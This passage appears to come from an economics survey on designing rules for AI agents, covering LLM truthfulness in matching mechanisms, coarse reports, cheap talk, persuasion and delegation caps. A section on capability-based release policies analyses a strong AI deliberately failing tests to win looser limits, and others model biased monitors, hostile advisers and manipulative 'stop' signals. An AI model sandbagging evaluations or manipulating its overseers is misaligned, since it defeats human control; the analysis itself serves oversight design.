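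They compared five rules. Three were deferred acceptance, its efficiency-adjusted variant, and the Boston mechanism. The fourth was *random serial dictatorship*, in which agents submit rankings and then, in random order, each get their highest-ranked remaining option. The fifth was *top trading cycles*, in which each student points to their favorite school and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. This always creates at least one closed loop, and every student in a loop gets the school they point to. The other students repeat the process with the remaining schools.

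| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Truthful models | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95%* | About 55%* |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | No | 87%* | About 70%* |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, generally higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Lowest of the five | Low in several experiments |

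\* For the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison with one human experiment.

The models were honest almost every time under random serial dictatorship, even though the rule isn't OSP when agents submit full rankings in advance. This result is the most damaging to the case for obviousness. The rule isn't OSP because an honest agent may come last in the order and get its worst option, while a dishonest one may come first and get something better.

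Top trading cycles is the exception among the strategy-proof rules, because Gemini was less truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted variant, which can reward misreporting. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models either misunderstood the more complex procedure or reasoned too strategically about it, but their data can't show which. GPT-5.2 also reported honestly less often in the hiring market than in the two school markets, although the rules were identical.

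Under the Boston mechanism, models that misreported often got a better match than they would have if everyone had been honest, usually at someone else's expense. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, misreporting often backfired. So the models could exploit a weak rule when the opportunity was clear enough. Better reasoning reduces the need for an obvious rule but makes strategy-proofness more important.

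The models may also have been recalling their training data rather than reasoning. Some of their explanations named the mechanism or its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. A designer who invents a new strategy-proof rule can't count on it being in the agents' training data.

Hoshino and colleagues also let the models negotiate in free text. With randomly assigned conversation partners, at most 60% of the runs in any setup ended in a stable match, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. When agents could choose whom to approach, a few setups reached 99% or 100%. Replacing conversation with a ranking generally helped, but this may be because a central procedure computed the match, not because the agents were limited in what they could say.

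### Mistakes and aims

These experiments gave the models a goal, such as maximizing profit, and measured how well they pursued it, so the results show much more about error than about intent. A designer who sees only a misreport can't tell whether error or intent caused it.

Two tests can help distinguish mistakes from deliberate misreports. Explaining the rules should reduce mistakes without changing what an agent wants, and a deliberate misreport should tend to benefit the agent. By these tests, the low bids in second-price auctions look like mistakes, and many of the false rankings under the Boston mechanism look strategic. Neither test is conclusive when the agent's objective is unknown, since a bid that loses money may serve some other goal, such as hurting a rival.

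The distinction matters because removing mistakes can hurt the designer. In the running model, an agent with full freedom and a bias of 0 or 0.4 causes an average loss of 0.08. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that modest requests earn a reward, and so asks for 0.2 less than it wants. The unbiased agent then chooses *t* − 0.2 and the biased one *t* + 0.2, and each causes a loss of 0.04. Correcting the agent's belief by explaining the rules would therefore double the designer's average loss.

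The designer couldn't get the same benefit by announcing a deduction of 0.2, because an agent that understood the deduction would ask for 0.2 more. Random mistakes wouldn't help either. If the agent's choices varied around its preferred action with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average loss would rise from 0.08 to 0.12, so a clearer format would be worth having.

In auctions, the effect also depends on the direction of the error. A seller who wants revenue should prefer a clock auction when the bidders are models that bid too low, because it corrects their error, but the same correction reduces revenue when the bidders are people who bid too high.

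### When a confusing rule is better

A designer may do better with a mechanism in which some agents can't identify their best strategy. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, call a mechanism *simple* if agents with a given level of sophistication can identify their best strategy. For agents that can recognize only obviously dominant strategies, the simple mechanisms are the obviously strategy-proof (OSP) ones. Agents' play is harder to predict in other mechanisms, but the designer may prefer every outcome that could result to what a simple mechanism would produce.

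In their example, a platform arranges trades between A and B, each of whom can buy or sell one unit of an asset. It is worth 0 or 2/3 to A, and 1/3 or 1 to B. Both values are low with probability 2/5 and both are high with probability 2/5, while each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/10. The buyer pays the platform a fee of 1/3 on top of the price. The best OSP mechanism works like this:

1. A can sell to B at a price of 0.
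2. If A declines, B can sell to A at a price of 1/3.
3. If B declines too, there is no trade.

When both values are high, both traders decline. Trade therefore happens three-fifths of the time, and the platform earns 1/5 on average.

Now suppose that when both have declined, A gets another chance to sell, at 2/3. If A's value is 0, its first decision is no longer obvious, because selling at once gives it nothing, while waiting could gain or lose it 2/3, depending on B. But a trade now happens whatever A decides, so the platform always earns 1/3, and any loss from confusion falls on A.

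Li and Dworczak show that when a single item is for sale, no confusing mechanism can guarantee the seller more than the best obviously strategy-proof (OSP) auction. The seller can still add an option that might raise revenue, such as letting bidders in a clock auction jump to a higher price. A bidder who reasons case by case will never jump, but one who doesn't reason this way might.

Their guarantee covers agents that are confused about strategy, but it still requires the designer to know which preferences are possible. The case for obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) also depends on the agents' ability, because more mechanisms are simple for agents that reason better. For an agent that recognizes any dominant strategy, every strategy-proof rule is simple, so insisting on OSP only reduces the designer's options.

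### What remains of the case for obviousness

Obvious choices still have the advantage of being easier to audit. If a funder promises to pay for whichever of three projects an AI picks, the choice shows which one the AI prefers, unless it made a mistake or cares about something beyond the award. Under a less obvious rule, the same choice might reflect a guess about other reviewers. But a single pick doesn't show how the AI ranks the other two projects.

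Auditors shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation alone. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the note about payments improved bids, but none of the 600 plans written with it repeated its point. Comparing the explanation with the choice can be more useful. Khaleti and colleagues used a program to flag bids that disagreed with the values in a model's reasoning. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's bids raised the share of the gap that the models closed within 768 tokens from 42–85% to 84–100%.

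Obviousness also still helps weaker models, which designers may use to save money or encounter because other people deploy them. These models' errors can affect others. For example, one mistaken school ranking can displace another student.

The remaining argument, distrust of the designer, doesn't depend on limited reasoning. However well an agent reasons, it can't see reports that the designer keeps hidden. Li proved that OSP mechanisms are the ones a designer can run using only promises that each agent can check for itself. A reassuring note can replace an obvious format only if the agent believes the note, and it may have good reason not to. In the school experiment, even the OSP prompt said that a school would remain available after a student declined it, although another student could take it before the next question. Zhu and colleagues have also run tests with false statements about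 safety but have not yet reported the results.

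## Coarse advice and the cost of lost information

Restricting an agent to coarse reports limits how much a biased agent can manipulate the designer, but it also limits how much information a helpful agent can pass on. When the designer acts on the agent's report, the size of both effects depends heavily on whether the designer can fix the response to each report in advance.

### Replies fixed in advance

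In the running model, the designer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into *k* equal cells and commit to one reply for each cell, its midpoint. With two cells, the replies are 0.25 and 0.75. An agent with bias *b* wants the action *t* + *b*, so it names the cell whose midpoint is closest to that action.

An unbiased agent names the cell that contains *t*. The error is then at most half a cell's width, and the average squared error is 1/(12*k*²).

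Now suppose the agent has an upward bias no larger than the cell width, 1/*k*. Consider a project whose *t* lies a distance *x* below the boundary between two cells. If *x* is smaller than *b*, the agent names the upper cell. The error is then 1/(2*k*) + *x*, when an honest answer would have made it 1/(2*k*) − *x*, so the squared error rises by 2*x*/*k*. Adding this up for all *x* from 0 to *b* gives *b*²/*k* at each boundary, and there are *k* − 1 boundaries. Averaging over the possible biases gives

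loss = 1/(12*k*²) + (1 − 1/*k*) × (mean of *b*²).

This formula was calculated for the running model and is not a published result. Its first term is the loss from missing information, and its second is the manipulation that remains. Adding cells reduces the first term and increases the second.

An agent with a downward bias names the lower cell for projects just above each boundary, but the extra errors are the same size as with an upward bias. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which way the agent is biased, although it does need to know this when it takes the lowest of three agents' peaks.

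In the running case, the mean of *b*² is 0.08. With two replies, the loss is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061, compared with 0.080 under full freedom. With three or more replies, a bias of 0.4 is larger than a cell and the formula no longer applies, but the losses are easy to compute directly.

| What the agent may choose from | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One fixed action, 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 2 midpoints | 0.061 |
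| 3 midpoints | 0.054 |
| 4 midpoints | 0.053 |
| 5 midpoints | 0.055 |
| Any action from 0 to 1 | 0.059 |
| Any action at all | 0.080 |

Much of the improvement comes because a list of midpoints stops the agent from choosing an action above 1, rather than from coarseness. A cap at 1 alone would reduce the loss to 0.059, a slightly smaller reduction than two midpoints give.

Midpoints are not always the best replies either. With two replies, the best pair in the running case is 0.33 and 0.67, for a loss of about 0.054. Moving the replies toward the middle makes an honest answer less useful, which raises the cost of lost information from 0.021 to 0.027. But it also makes a false answer less harmful, which lowers the cost of manipulation from 0.040 to 0.027.

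If the bias is small, limiting agents to two replies does more harm than good. By the formula, *k* midpoints are better than full freedom only if the mean of *b*² exceeds 1/(12*k*), which for two replies means a typical bias above about 0.20. If every agent had a bias of 0.1, the loss would be 0.026 with two midpoints and only 0.010 with full freedom.

### Talk without commitment

These numbers hold only if the designer keeps its promise, which it will be tempted to break. In the running case with replies of 0.25 and 0.75, the biased agent answers "high" for nine projects in ten. The average *t* after "high" is only about 0.62, so the designer would rather choose 0.62 than the promised 0.75. An agent that foresees this will answer differently. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for communication in which lying carries no penalty in itself and neither side can commit.

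Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk becomes coarse even when no one limits it. In equilibrium, the agent in effect reveals only which of several intervals the fact lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

Suppose the designer knows the bias is 0.1. If the agent answers "low" below some cut *c* and "high" above it, the designer's best replies are the midpoints of the two intervals, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. An agent at the cut must be indifferent between the two replies, so the action it wants, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them. This gives *c* = 0.3, with replies of 0.15 and 0.65. The average loss is about 0.031.

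A third message could not add any information. The agent is indifferent at every cut only if each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would then need a total length of more than 1.2, but the whole range has length 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formulas. An equilibrium with *j* messages exists only if the bias *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. A designer who knew that an agent had a bias of 0.4 would therefore learn nothing from its messages. The loss in an equilibrium with *j* messages is 1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

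Even a tiny bias destroys a lot of detail. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses these equilibria as a benchmark for language models and calculates that a bias of 0.01 leaves only seven intervals, from 0.023 wide at the bottom to 0.263 at the top. By Jain and Roy's formula, the designer loses about 0.0033, roughly 33 times the 0.0001 it would lose by letting the agent choose the action. Whenever cheap talk conveys any information in this model, the designer loses less by letting the agent decide.

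*Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk is a good first model for AI advice because language models usually answer after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a reporting policy that others can verify. If so, shortening the answer offers less protection than the previous calculation suggests. Jain and Roy show that both sides do better in an equilibrium with more messages. So a designer who knows the agent's bias gains nothing by allowing fewer messages than the agent could credibly use, and a higher limit has no effect. The protection in the first calculation came from the fixed replies, which stop the designer from reacting to the report in ways the agent would exploit or try to offset.

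Another way to get more information from an adviser is to control what it knows about the stakes. In Jain and Roy's model, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. When demand looks strong, the manager wants to expand by more than headquarters does, so good news about demand makes the manager's account of local conditions less credible. In their main example, publishing a demand study in full would let the manager make five distinctions after bad news and none after good news. The best study is less precise, and allows four distinctions after one report and two after the other. A funder faces a similar choice about what to tell a reviewer that gets more lenient as the budget grows.

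### Advisers whose bias is unknown

Stock analysts are a human example of advisers with uncertain motives. Some want investors to do well, and others want to please the companies they rate. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives prevents reports from revealing everything the analyst knows. Rating categories like those brokerages use then arise by themselves in equilibrium. Analysts with good incentives can never credibly report good news, though under some conditions they can credibly report bad news.

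The running case has an equilibrium of the same kind. Suppose the agent may answer only "low" or "high" and the designer can't commit. The unbiased agent answers "low" when *t* is below about 0.38, and the biased one always answers "high". The designer takes the action 0.19 after "low" and 0.57 after "high". Only unbiased agents answer "low", so the designer can take that answer at face value. The average *t* after "high" would be 0.69 if all agents were unbiased, but the designer chooses a lower action because biased agents also answer "high" when *t* is low.

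This equilibrium loses about 0.061, almost the same as committing to two midpoints. Allowing a third message adds an equilibrium that loses about 0.055. So a two-message limit would hurt the designer slightly here if the two sides would otherwise settle on the better equilibrium. They might not, because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the designer ignores everything the agent says.

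A designer who fears outright hostility should limit reports differently. For an adviser that is either truthful or as harmful as possible, Dworczak and Smolin prove that the user's best rule always amounts to a *trust region*, a set of reports the user accepts at face value. The user treats any report outside the region as the closest one inside. When the question is whether a statement is true, the trust region is a range of probabilities, and the user treats any more extreme report as the nearest end of the range.

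Suppose the adviser's honest estimates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the user's loss is the squared error. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for an adviser that is truthful with probability 0.9 gives a trust region from about 24% to 76%. The user accepts a report of 60% as it stands but treats 99% as 76%. If that probability is 0.8, the region shrinks to between 33% and 67%.

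A hostile adviser gains most from extreme reports. If the user trusted them fully, the adviser could report 99% for a statement it knew to be false. Under the best rule, a hostile adviser never needs to send a moderate report, so the user can believe moderate reports. If the number of possible reports is finite, the user also does not need to commit to the rule in advance, because its reply to each report is already the user's best one given how a hostile adviser would behave. A form based on this result would keep a fine scale in the middle and merge reports only at the ends, whereas equal cells discard detail across the whole scale.

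Pulling the replies toward the middle also helps in the running model if the agent is either unbiased or hostile. With replies at 0.25 and 0.75, a hostile agent causes an average loss of 0.27, compared with 0.58 when it can choose any action from 0 to 1. The agent is then worth consulting if the chance that it is unbiased exceeds 75%, rather than 86% under free choice. Replies closer to 1/2 lower this requirement further, and some pair of replies helps whenever the chance exceeds 50%. But at 60%, even the best replies, 0.45 and 0.55, reduce the average loss by only 3% compared with ignoring the agent.

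Limits on what an AI is told can also be uneven. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a designer who delegates to an AI should let its inputs be informative about, for instance, who will benefit from a treatment, but restrict how informative they are about who will be harmed. A hostile AI could use precise information about harm to choose its victims.

### Learning about the adviser

All these rules work better if the designer knows more about the agent's objective, but a short report can make that objective harder to learn. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, studies an expert who shares the advisee's goal but wants to look competent. The expert can recommend an action outright or give a condition for taking it. Conditional advice is more accurate if the expert is competent, but it can be used to test the expert.

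In one of Davies's cases, there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent. The simple advice is right half the time either way, so its outcome leaves that estimate at 25%. The conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and 50% of the time from an incompetent one, or 60% overall. If it turns out right, the chance that the expert is competent rises to 37.5%, and if it turns out wrong, the chance falls to about 6%. An expert that would lose more from looking incompetent than it would gain from looking competent may therefore keep its advice simple.

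A designer who demands a yes or no makes this choice for the agent. The designer loses some accuracy on each decision and also a chance to learn whether the agent is any good. Over many decisions, losing that chance could matter more, although even yes-or-no answers reveal something about the agent if the designer can later check whether they were right.

Testing may be a better way to learn about bias than reading longer reports. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) show how to measure an AI's responsiveness to the facts when nobody can vary those facts. The tester varies users' stated preferences and prior beliefs independently of each other and observes how the advice changes. In their model, tilted advice does the most damage when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions.

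### Persuasion with few messages

Unlike cheap talk, *Bayesian persuasion* assumes that the adviser can commit to a way of reporting. The adviser announces in advance which message it will send in each situation, and the listener updates its beliefs correctly. This fits an advertiser setting up a campaign, and it might fit an AI system if its users could study how it had answered in many similar cases.

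Aybas and Turkel (2024), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, give an example in which the listener does better when the adviser has fewer messages to choose from. The listener is a customer, and the adviser is an advertiser who wants clicks or purchases. The product is a poor match for 65% of customers, a weak match for 10% and a strong match for 25%, and the advertiser knows how well it matches each customer. A customer hides the ad if a poor match is at least two-thirds likely, clicks if a weak match is, buys if a strong match is, and otherwise does nothing.

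With three ads, the advertiser aims one at weak matches and another at strong matches, then adds poor matches to both audiences until they make up a third of each. Customers respond just often enough to make this worthwhile, and 52.5% of them click or buy. The other 47.5% see the third ad and can be certain from it that the match is poor.

With two ads, the advertiser can no longer address weak and strong matches separately. It aims one ad at strong matches, who must still make up two-thirds of the audience. All the weak matches now see this ad too, which leaves room for far fewer poor matches, about 7% of the audience. The ad reaches 37.5% of customers, and the other 62.5% learn for certain that the match is poor.

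On the example's payoff scale, the average customer gets about 44 with three ads and 56 with two, compared with 70 under full information. A customer who sees a persuasive ad is indifferent between responding and doing nothing, so the whole gain comes from recognizing poor matches more often. The UK AI Security Institute has asked whether limiting the form of a message can make a deceptive AI reveal more, and this example is one case where the answer is yes. However, the result depends on the adviser's commitment, on its caring only about what the customer does, and on having at least three kinds of customer. With only two kinds, cutting the number of messages would leave one message, which would convey no information.

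A later version of Aybas and Turkel's paper omits this example and focuses on the adviser's payoff. If the adviser's worst outcome counts as zero, going from *k* messages to *k* + 1 can raise its payoff by at most a fraction 2/(*k* − 1) of its current level. A third message can triple the payoff, while an eleventh can add at most 22%. A designer who wants to weaken a persuasive adviser will usually have to cut the number of messages to a few.

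The later version also describes how a persuasive adviser with few categories reserves them for the most likely favorable situations, then adds bad cases to each until any more would stop the listener from acting on it. Suppose half of all investments are sound, and investors buy only if an investment is at least 80% likely to be sound. An adviser can then label 62.5% of investments "sound", including all the sound ones and a quarter of the rest.

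Aybas and Turkel connect this to ratings of collateralized debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks divide into slices by risk. The economists John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 of these deals, issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from a major rating agency. On average, the agency gave 75.5% of each deal its top rating, while only 63.4% qualified for it under the agency's own model. Among deals issued before April 2007, just 1.3% of the top-rated slices met the agency's published standard for default risk. The coarse rating scale didn't prevent inflated ratings, because so much depended on reaching the top category.

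### What coarse reports cost in other settings

Economists and computer scientists have also measured how much is lost when reports are coarse but honest, either because honesty is optimal or because the researchers assume it. The loss is often small, but each result holds only under certain conditions.

*Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies auctions in which each bidder can send only one of *k* messages. Suppose again that there are two bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two messages each, the best rule is the standby offer described earlier, with cutoffs of 1/3 and 2/3. The winner's value then averages 0.648, compared with 0.667 in a clock auction. Using a cutoff of 1/2 for both bidders lowers the average to 0.625 because ties are more common.

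In this case, the best rule that gives each bidder *k* possible messages loses 1/(6(2*k* − 1)²). With four messages, the loss is about 0.0034, or half a percent of the full value. For a fixed number of bidders with independent values, the loss generally falls at least as fast as 1/*k*². But the seller has to treat bidders differently and know how values are distributed in order to set the cutoffs.

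In *Coarse Matching*, McAfee (2002) studied how to pair members of two groups, such as workers and machines, when a pair's output is the product of the two partners' qualities. Total output is highest when the best are paired with the best, and so on down the ranking. McAfee showed that dividing each group into two classes by quality and pairing at random within corresponding classes achieves at least half of the gain that perfect sorting has over random pairing. This holds when the distributions of quality satisfy two regularity conditions, which exclude very heavy tails. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, average output is 0.250 with random pairing, 0.3125 with two classes and 0.333 with perfect sorting, so two classes achieve three-quarters of the gain.

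A voter's ranking of the options can be very long, but it leaves out how strongly the voter prefers one option to another. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) measured the resulting loss in *The Distortion of Cardinal Preferences in Voting*. A voting rule's *distortion* is the total value voters get from the best option divided by the total value they get from the option the rule picks, in the worst case consistent with their votes. If voters' values are unrestricted, distortion can be infinite.

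Suppose each voter's values add up to 1, and ten projects get almost equal numbers of first-place votes. The narrow winner's supporters may value every project at 0.1, while everyone else values the winner at zero and shares a strong second choice. Another project can then be worth about 50 times as much as the winner. In general, the worst-case ratio grows with the square of the number of options. Asking voters for full rankings instead of one name improves that ratio by at most a constant factor, unless the rule uses chance.

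Using only rankings does much less harm if voters and options have positions in some space and each voter wants the winner to be close by. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* that a rule using only rankings can then keep the total distance between voters and the winner within three times the minimum. No such rule can guarantee better without using chance. To see why, suppose options A and B are two miles apart. Half the voters live at B, and the other half live almost midway but slightly closer to A. The vote is a tie, and the average distance is about 1.5 miles if the rule picks A but 0.5 if it picks B. These results assume that voters rank the options honestly, which by Gibbard's theorem a designer usually can't take for granted.

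### When coarseness pays

In the running model and in the auction, merging two neighboring cases causes little loss because the best decision is nearly the same for both. Halving the width of the cells cuts that loss to about a quarter. Rankings can cause a much larger loss because a voter who barely cares may submit the same ranking as one who cares enormously.

A coarse report is most useful when the agent's bias is large, the right decision changes gradually with the facts, and no rare case depends on a detail the report omits. The designer must also be able to commit in advance to how it will respond to each message, or have another reason to think that allowing fewer messages will make the remaining ones more informative.

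The condition about rare cases is easy to overlook because averages can hide it. Suppose one project in a thousand in the running case is dangerous, and giving it any money causes the designer a loss of 100. The agent can recognize such projects and, whatever its bias, wants to stop them too. With full freedom, it gives them nothing, and the average loss stays at about 0.080. If it can reply only 0.25 or 0.75, every dangerous project gets money, which raises the average loss from 0.061 to 0.161, about twice the loss with full freedom.

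Dividing the scale into more cells doesn't help, because even the lowest midpoint results in some payout. Adding one message, "stop", brings the loss back to about 0.061. Without that message, allowing only two replies is worse than allowing any reply whenever the probability of danger times the damage exceeds about 0.019, which is how much the two-reply limit reduces the loss on ordinary projects.

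The extra message gives the agent a new way to manipulate the designer. An agent that wanted to block good projects could answer "stop" every time, and if the designer always obeyed, the average loss would be about 0.33. The designer can limit this by having "stop" trigger a human review instead of a rejection, so that a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time. The message also doesn't help if the agent doesn't mind the danger. An adviser trying to persuade with only a few categories has reason to hide unlikely risks among ordinary cases, so the designer has to decide which rare cases get their own message.

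## Limiting the set of permitted actions

When an AI agent pays out grants or runs code itself, the designer can't discount its report before the action is taken, but can still rule out some actions in advance. Economists call this problem *delegation*, and Bengt Holmström began its formal study in the late 1970s. A superior can't check the facts that a subordinate acts on, but can see which action the subordinate takes. The superior therefore sets the permitted actions in advance, and the subordinate chooses the one it prefers. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the limits on an AI agent might apply to spending, tool use or authorization.

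Any way of questioning a single agent without payments or chance amounts to offering it a menu of actions. This is called the menu principle, and it means the designer loses nothing by choosing a set of permitted actions and letting the agent pick from it. A short list of fixed replies is one such menu.

### When the designer knows the bias

Suppose the designer in the running model knows the bias *b* and sets a cap *c* on the action. The agent wants *t* + *b*, so the cap binds on projects with *t* above *c* − *b*, which all get the action *c*. The best single action for a group of projects is their average *t*, here (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, and setting *c* equal to it gives *c* = 1 − *b*. For a bias of 0.4, the cap is 0.6 and the average loss is about 0.075, compared with 0.160 under full freedom and 0.083 under the best fixed action. Once the bias reaches 1/2, the designer does best to fix the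 action at 1/2.

The designer could also forbid a range of actions of width *g* in the middle of the permitted set. An agent that wants an action in this gap chooses the nearer end instead, which is sometimes lower than it would like and sometimes higher. These shifts cancel on average, but they add *g*³/12 to the designer's average squared error, whatever the agent's bias. In the running model, if the designer knows the bias, a gap therefore only does harm.

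Intervals are often the best permitted sets in more general models too. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyzes the case where the agent's bias can vary with the facts, and shows that a single interval is best if the agent's preferences are similar enough to the designer's.

An exception can arise when *t* clusters around a few values. In an example adapted from *Random Cap* (2026), *t* is always close to 0.4 or 0.9, and the agent has a bias of 0.1. If the designer permits only the actions 0.4 and 0.9, the agent chooses 0.4 when it wants 0.5 and 0.9 when it wants 1.0. Both choices are almost exactly what the designer wants. Under a cap of 0.9, the agent would instead choose 0.5 when *t* is near 0.4.

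### One cap for an unknown bias

Bergemann and colleagues ask what the designer should do if it knows only how likely each bias is. They allow it to offer several permitted sets and let the agent choose among them by reporting its bias. Their answer is a single cap for every agent, at

cap = 1 − √(mean of *b*²).

No menu of permitted sets does better, so the designer gains nothing by asking the agent about its bias. The result requires every possible bias to be between zero and the cap, inclusive.

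In the running case, the mean of *b*² is 0.08, so the cap is about 0.717. The larger bias is 0.4, which satisfies the condition. The cap binds on an unbiased agent for 28% of projects, whose average *t* is 0.141 above the cap. It binds on a biased agent for 68% of projects, whose average *t* is 0.059 below the cap. In both cases, the share of projects multiplied by the average distance from the cap is 0.04, so raising the cap slightly would do as much harm with a biased agent as good with an unbiased one.

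| What the agent may do | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the action is always 1/2 | 0.083 |
| Choose any action | 0.080 |
| Choose between the best two fixed replies | 0.054 |
| Choose any action up to 0.717 | 0.044 |
| Choose any action if unbiased, or up to 0.6 if biased (the designer sees the bias) | 0.037 |

The cap gives the designer most of the benefit of knowing the agent's bias. Under the cap, the designer loses 0.008 when the agent is unbiased and 0.080 when it is biased.

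Asking the agent how biased it is doesn't help, because the designer would like to give a more biased agent a tighter cap, while a more biased agent has more to gain from a looser one. Suppose the designer offers a cap of 0.75 to agents that say they are unbiased and 0.70 to those that admit a bias. Lying then raises the biased agent's payoff by 0.023. The designer could try to deter the lie by cutting a gap into the looser set, so that a range of actions below the cap is forbidden. To cancel the gain from lying, the gap would have to lower the biased agent's payoff by 0.023. But it would lower the designer's payoff by at least as much whenever an honest unbiased agent used that set, and the looser cap is worth only 0.004 to the designer.

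Whether a single cap is best depends on how fast the designer's loss grows with the size of an error. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, found that a single cap is best for any distribution of upward biases if the loss is curved enough, and that otherwise it is better to let the agent choose between sets of permitted actions. If the designer's loss equaled the size of the error, a gap in the permitted actions would not increase its expected loss as long as half the gap's width was less than the agent's bias. The designer could then offer one set of moderate actions and another with low and high actions but no middle ones. Less biased agents would choose the second set because they still have a use for its low actions.

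The formula for the cap fails when some possible bias is larger than the cap. Suppose 90% of agents are unbiased and 10% have a bias of 0.9. The formula gives 0.715, but the best single cap is 0.76. An agent with a bias of 0.9 takes the highest permitted action on every project, so the formula overstates the harm from raising the cap.

More uncertainty about the bias usually hurts the designer. If every agent in the running case had the average bias of 0.2, the best cap would reduce the loss to 0.029. But when the average bias is large, uncertainty can help. A known bias of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.075, but the loss falls to 0.070 if the bias is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55. The cap limits what the more biased agent can do and leaves the other one room to use its information. Bergemann and colleagues show that, for symmetric distributions that meet their condition, slightly more spread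 in the bias helps whenever the cap is less than twice the average bias.

### Biases that point the other way

A cap does not protect against an agent that prefers lower actions than the designer does. An agent with a bias of −0.4 never asks for more than 0.6, so a cap of 0.717 never affects it, and the designer loses 0.16, the same as with no cap. A designer who knew of this bias would set a floor at 0.4 instead.

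If biases of 0.4 and −0.4 are equally likely, the best interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and gives a loss of 0.075. The loss would be the same if the designer knew the direction, because the floor never affects an agent that wants too much and the cap never affects one that wants too little. Not knowing the direction increases the loss when the agent may also be unbiased, because both limits then restrict an unbiased agent. If half of all agents are unbiased and the rest are split evenly between the two biases, the best interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.77 and gives a loss of about 0.046, slightly more than the 0.044 if the biased half all lean upward. A hostile agent does much more damage. If it could choose anything from 0 to 0.717, its average damage would be about 0.43, down from 0.58 when the limit is 1.

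### Permissions that depend on tested capability

Several AI companies use a model's scores on capability tests to set the conditions of its release. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such a policy gives a model a reason to underperform. They assume that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The release conditions are then safe from manipulation only if a lower score never leads to looser conditions.

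Suppose a weak AI has a bias of 0.1 and a strong one has a bias of 0.3. Going by bias alone, the designer would cap the weak AI's actions at 0.9 and the strong AI's at 0.7. But the strong AI would then fail the capability test on purpose to get the higher cap. If the two types are equally likely and both can take any action up to 0.9, the designer does best with a common cap of about 0.78, and the test is useless for setting permissions.

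If the biases are reversed, the strong AI gets 0.9 and the weak one gets 0.7. The strong AI has no reason to hide its ability, and the weak AI can't pass the test, so the designer does as well as if it could see both capability and bias.

The test can also work when the strong AI is the more biased one, if the weak AI is weak enough. If the weak AI can't take any action above 0.6, a cap of 0.6 after a low score doesn't restrict it. The strong AI would rather pass and get 0.7.

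The designer might instead have a second AI monitor the first and set its cap, if the monitor can detect the first AI's bias by reading its reasoning. An unbiased monitor would reduce the loss in the running case to 0.037. But a monitor with its own upward bias of 0.1 would set a cap of 0.8 for a biased agent and a floor of 0.2 for an unbiased one. The loss would then be 0.045, slightly higher than under the single cap of 0.717, which needs no monitor.

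### When doubt calls for more freedom

So far, the designer has known how an agent ranks the remaining actions when its favorite is forbidden. Alonso, Gan and Hu (*Robust Delegation*, 2026) drop that assumption. Their designer knows what the agent would choose if it were free, but not what it would choose when its favorite is forbidden, and looks for the permitted set with the best worst-case result. They find that for broad classes of preferences, the best sets are *convex*, meaning that they contain every point on the straight line between any two of their members. When an action is a single number, a convex set is an interval.

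The clustered example shows why gaps in the permitted set are dangerous. The designer permitted only 0.4 and 0.9, expecting an agent that wanted 0.5 to choose 0.4 because it was closer. If the agent dislikes going too low much more than going too high, it chooses 0.9, and the designer's error is 0.5. If everything from 0.4 to 0.9 is permitted, the agent can choose 0.5, and the error is only 0.1. The same argument applies to any gap, because an action inside it is never worse for the designer than the worse of its two ends. Alonso and colleagues also show that if an interval is best for some range of possible preferences, it remains best when the designer considers a wider range, up to the widest class they study.

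When an action has several parts, limiting one part can change the others. Suppose an AI adjusts two lines of a grant's budget up or down from a standard amount. The AI and the funder want to move the budget in the same direction, but when the AI wants to move it a distance *d* from the standard, the funder wants to move it only 0.6*d*. The funder could limit the total distance, which would work very well if the AI responded by making a smaller change in the same proportions.

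But the funder doesn't know that the AI will respond this way. Alonso and colleagues assume only that, along any straight line toward its favorite action, the AI prefers actions closer to the favorite. It might therefore choose any permitted budget with no other permitted budget on the straight line between that budget and its favorite. With a limit of 0.43, an AI that wants to move a distance of 1 could end up as much as 65 degrees off the agreed direction. For example, it might keep most of the increase in one budget line and drop the change to the other.

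The table gives the funder's average squared error when all directions are equally likely and *d* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Limit on the total change | If the AI keeps the agreed direction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| No limit | 0.053 | 0.053 |

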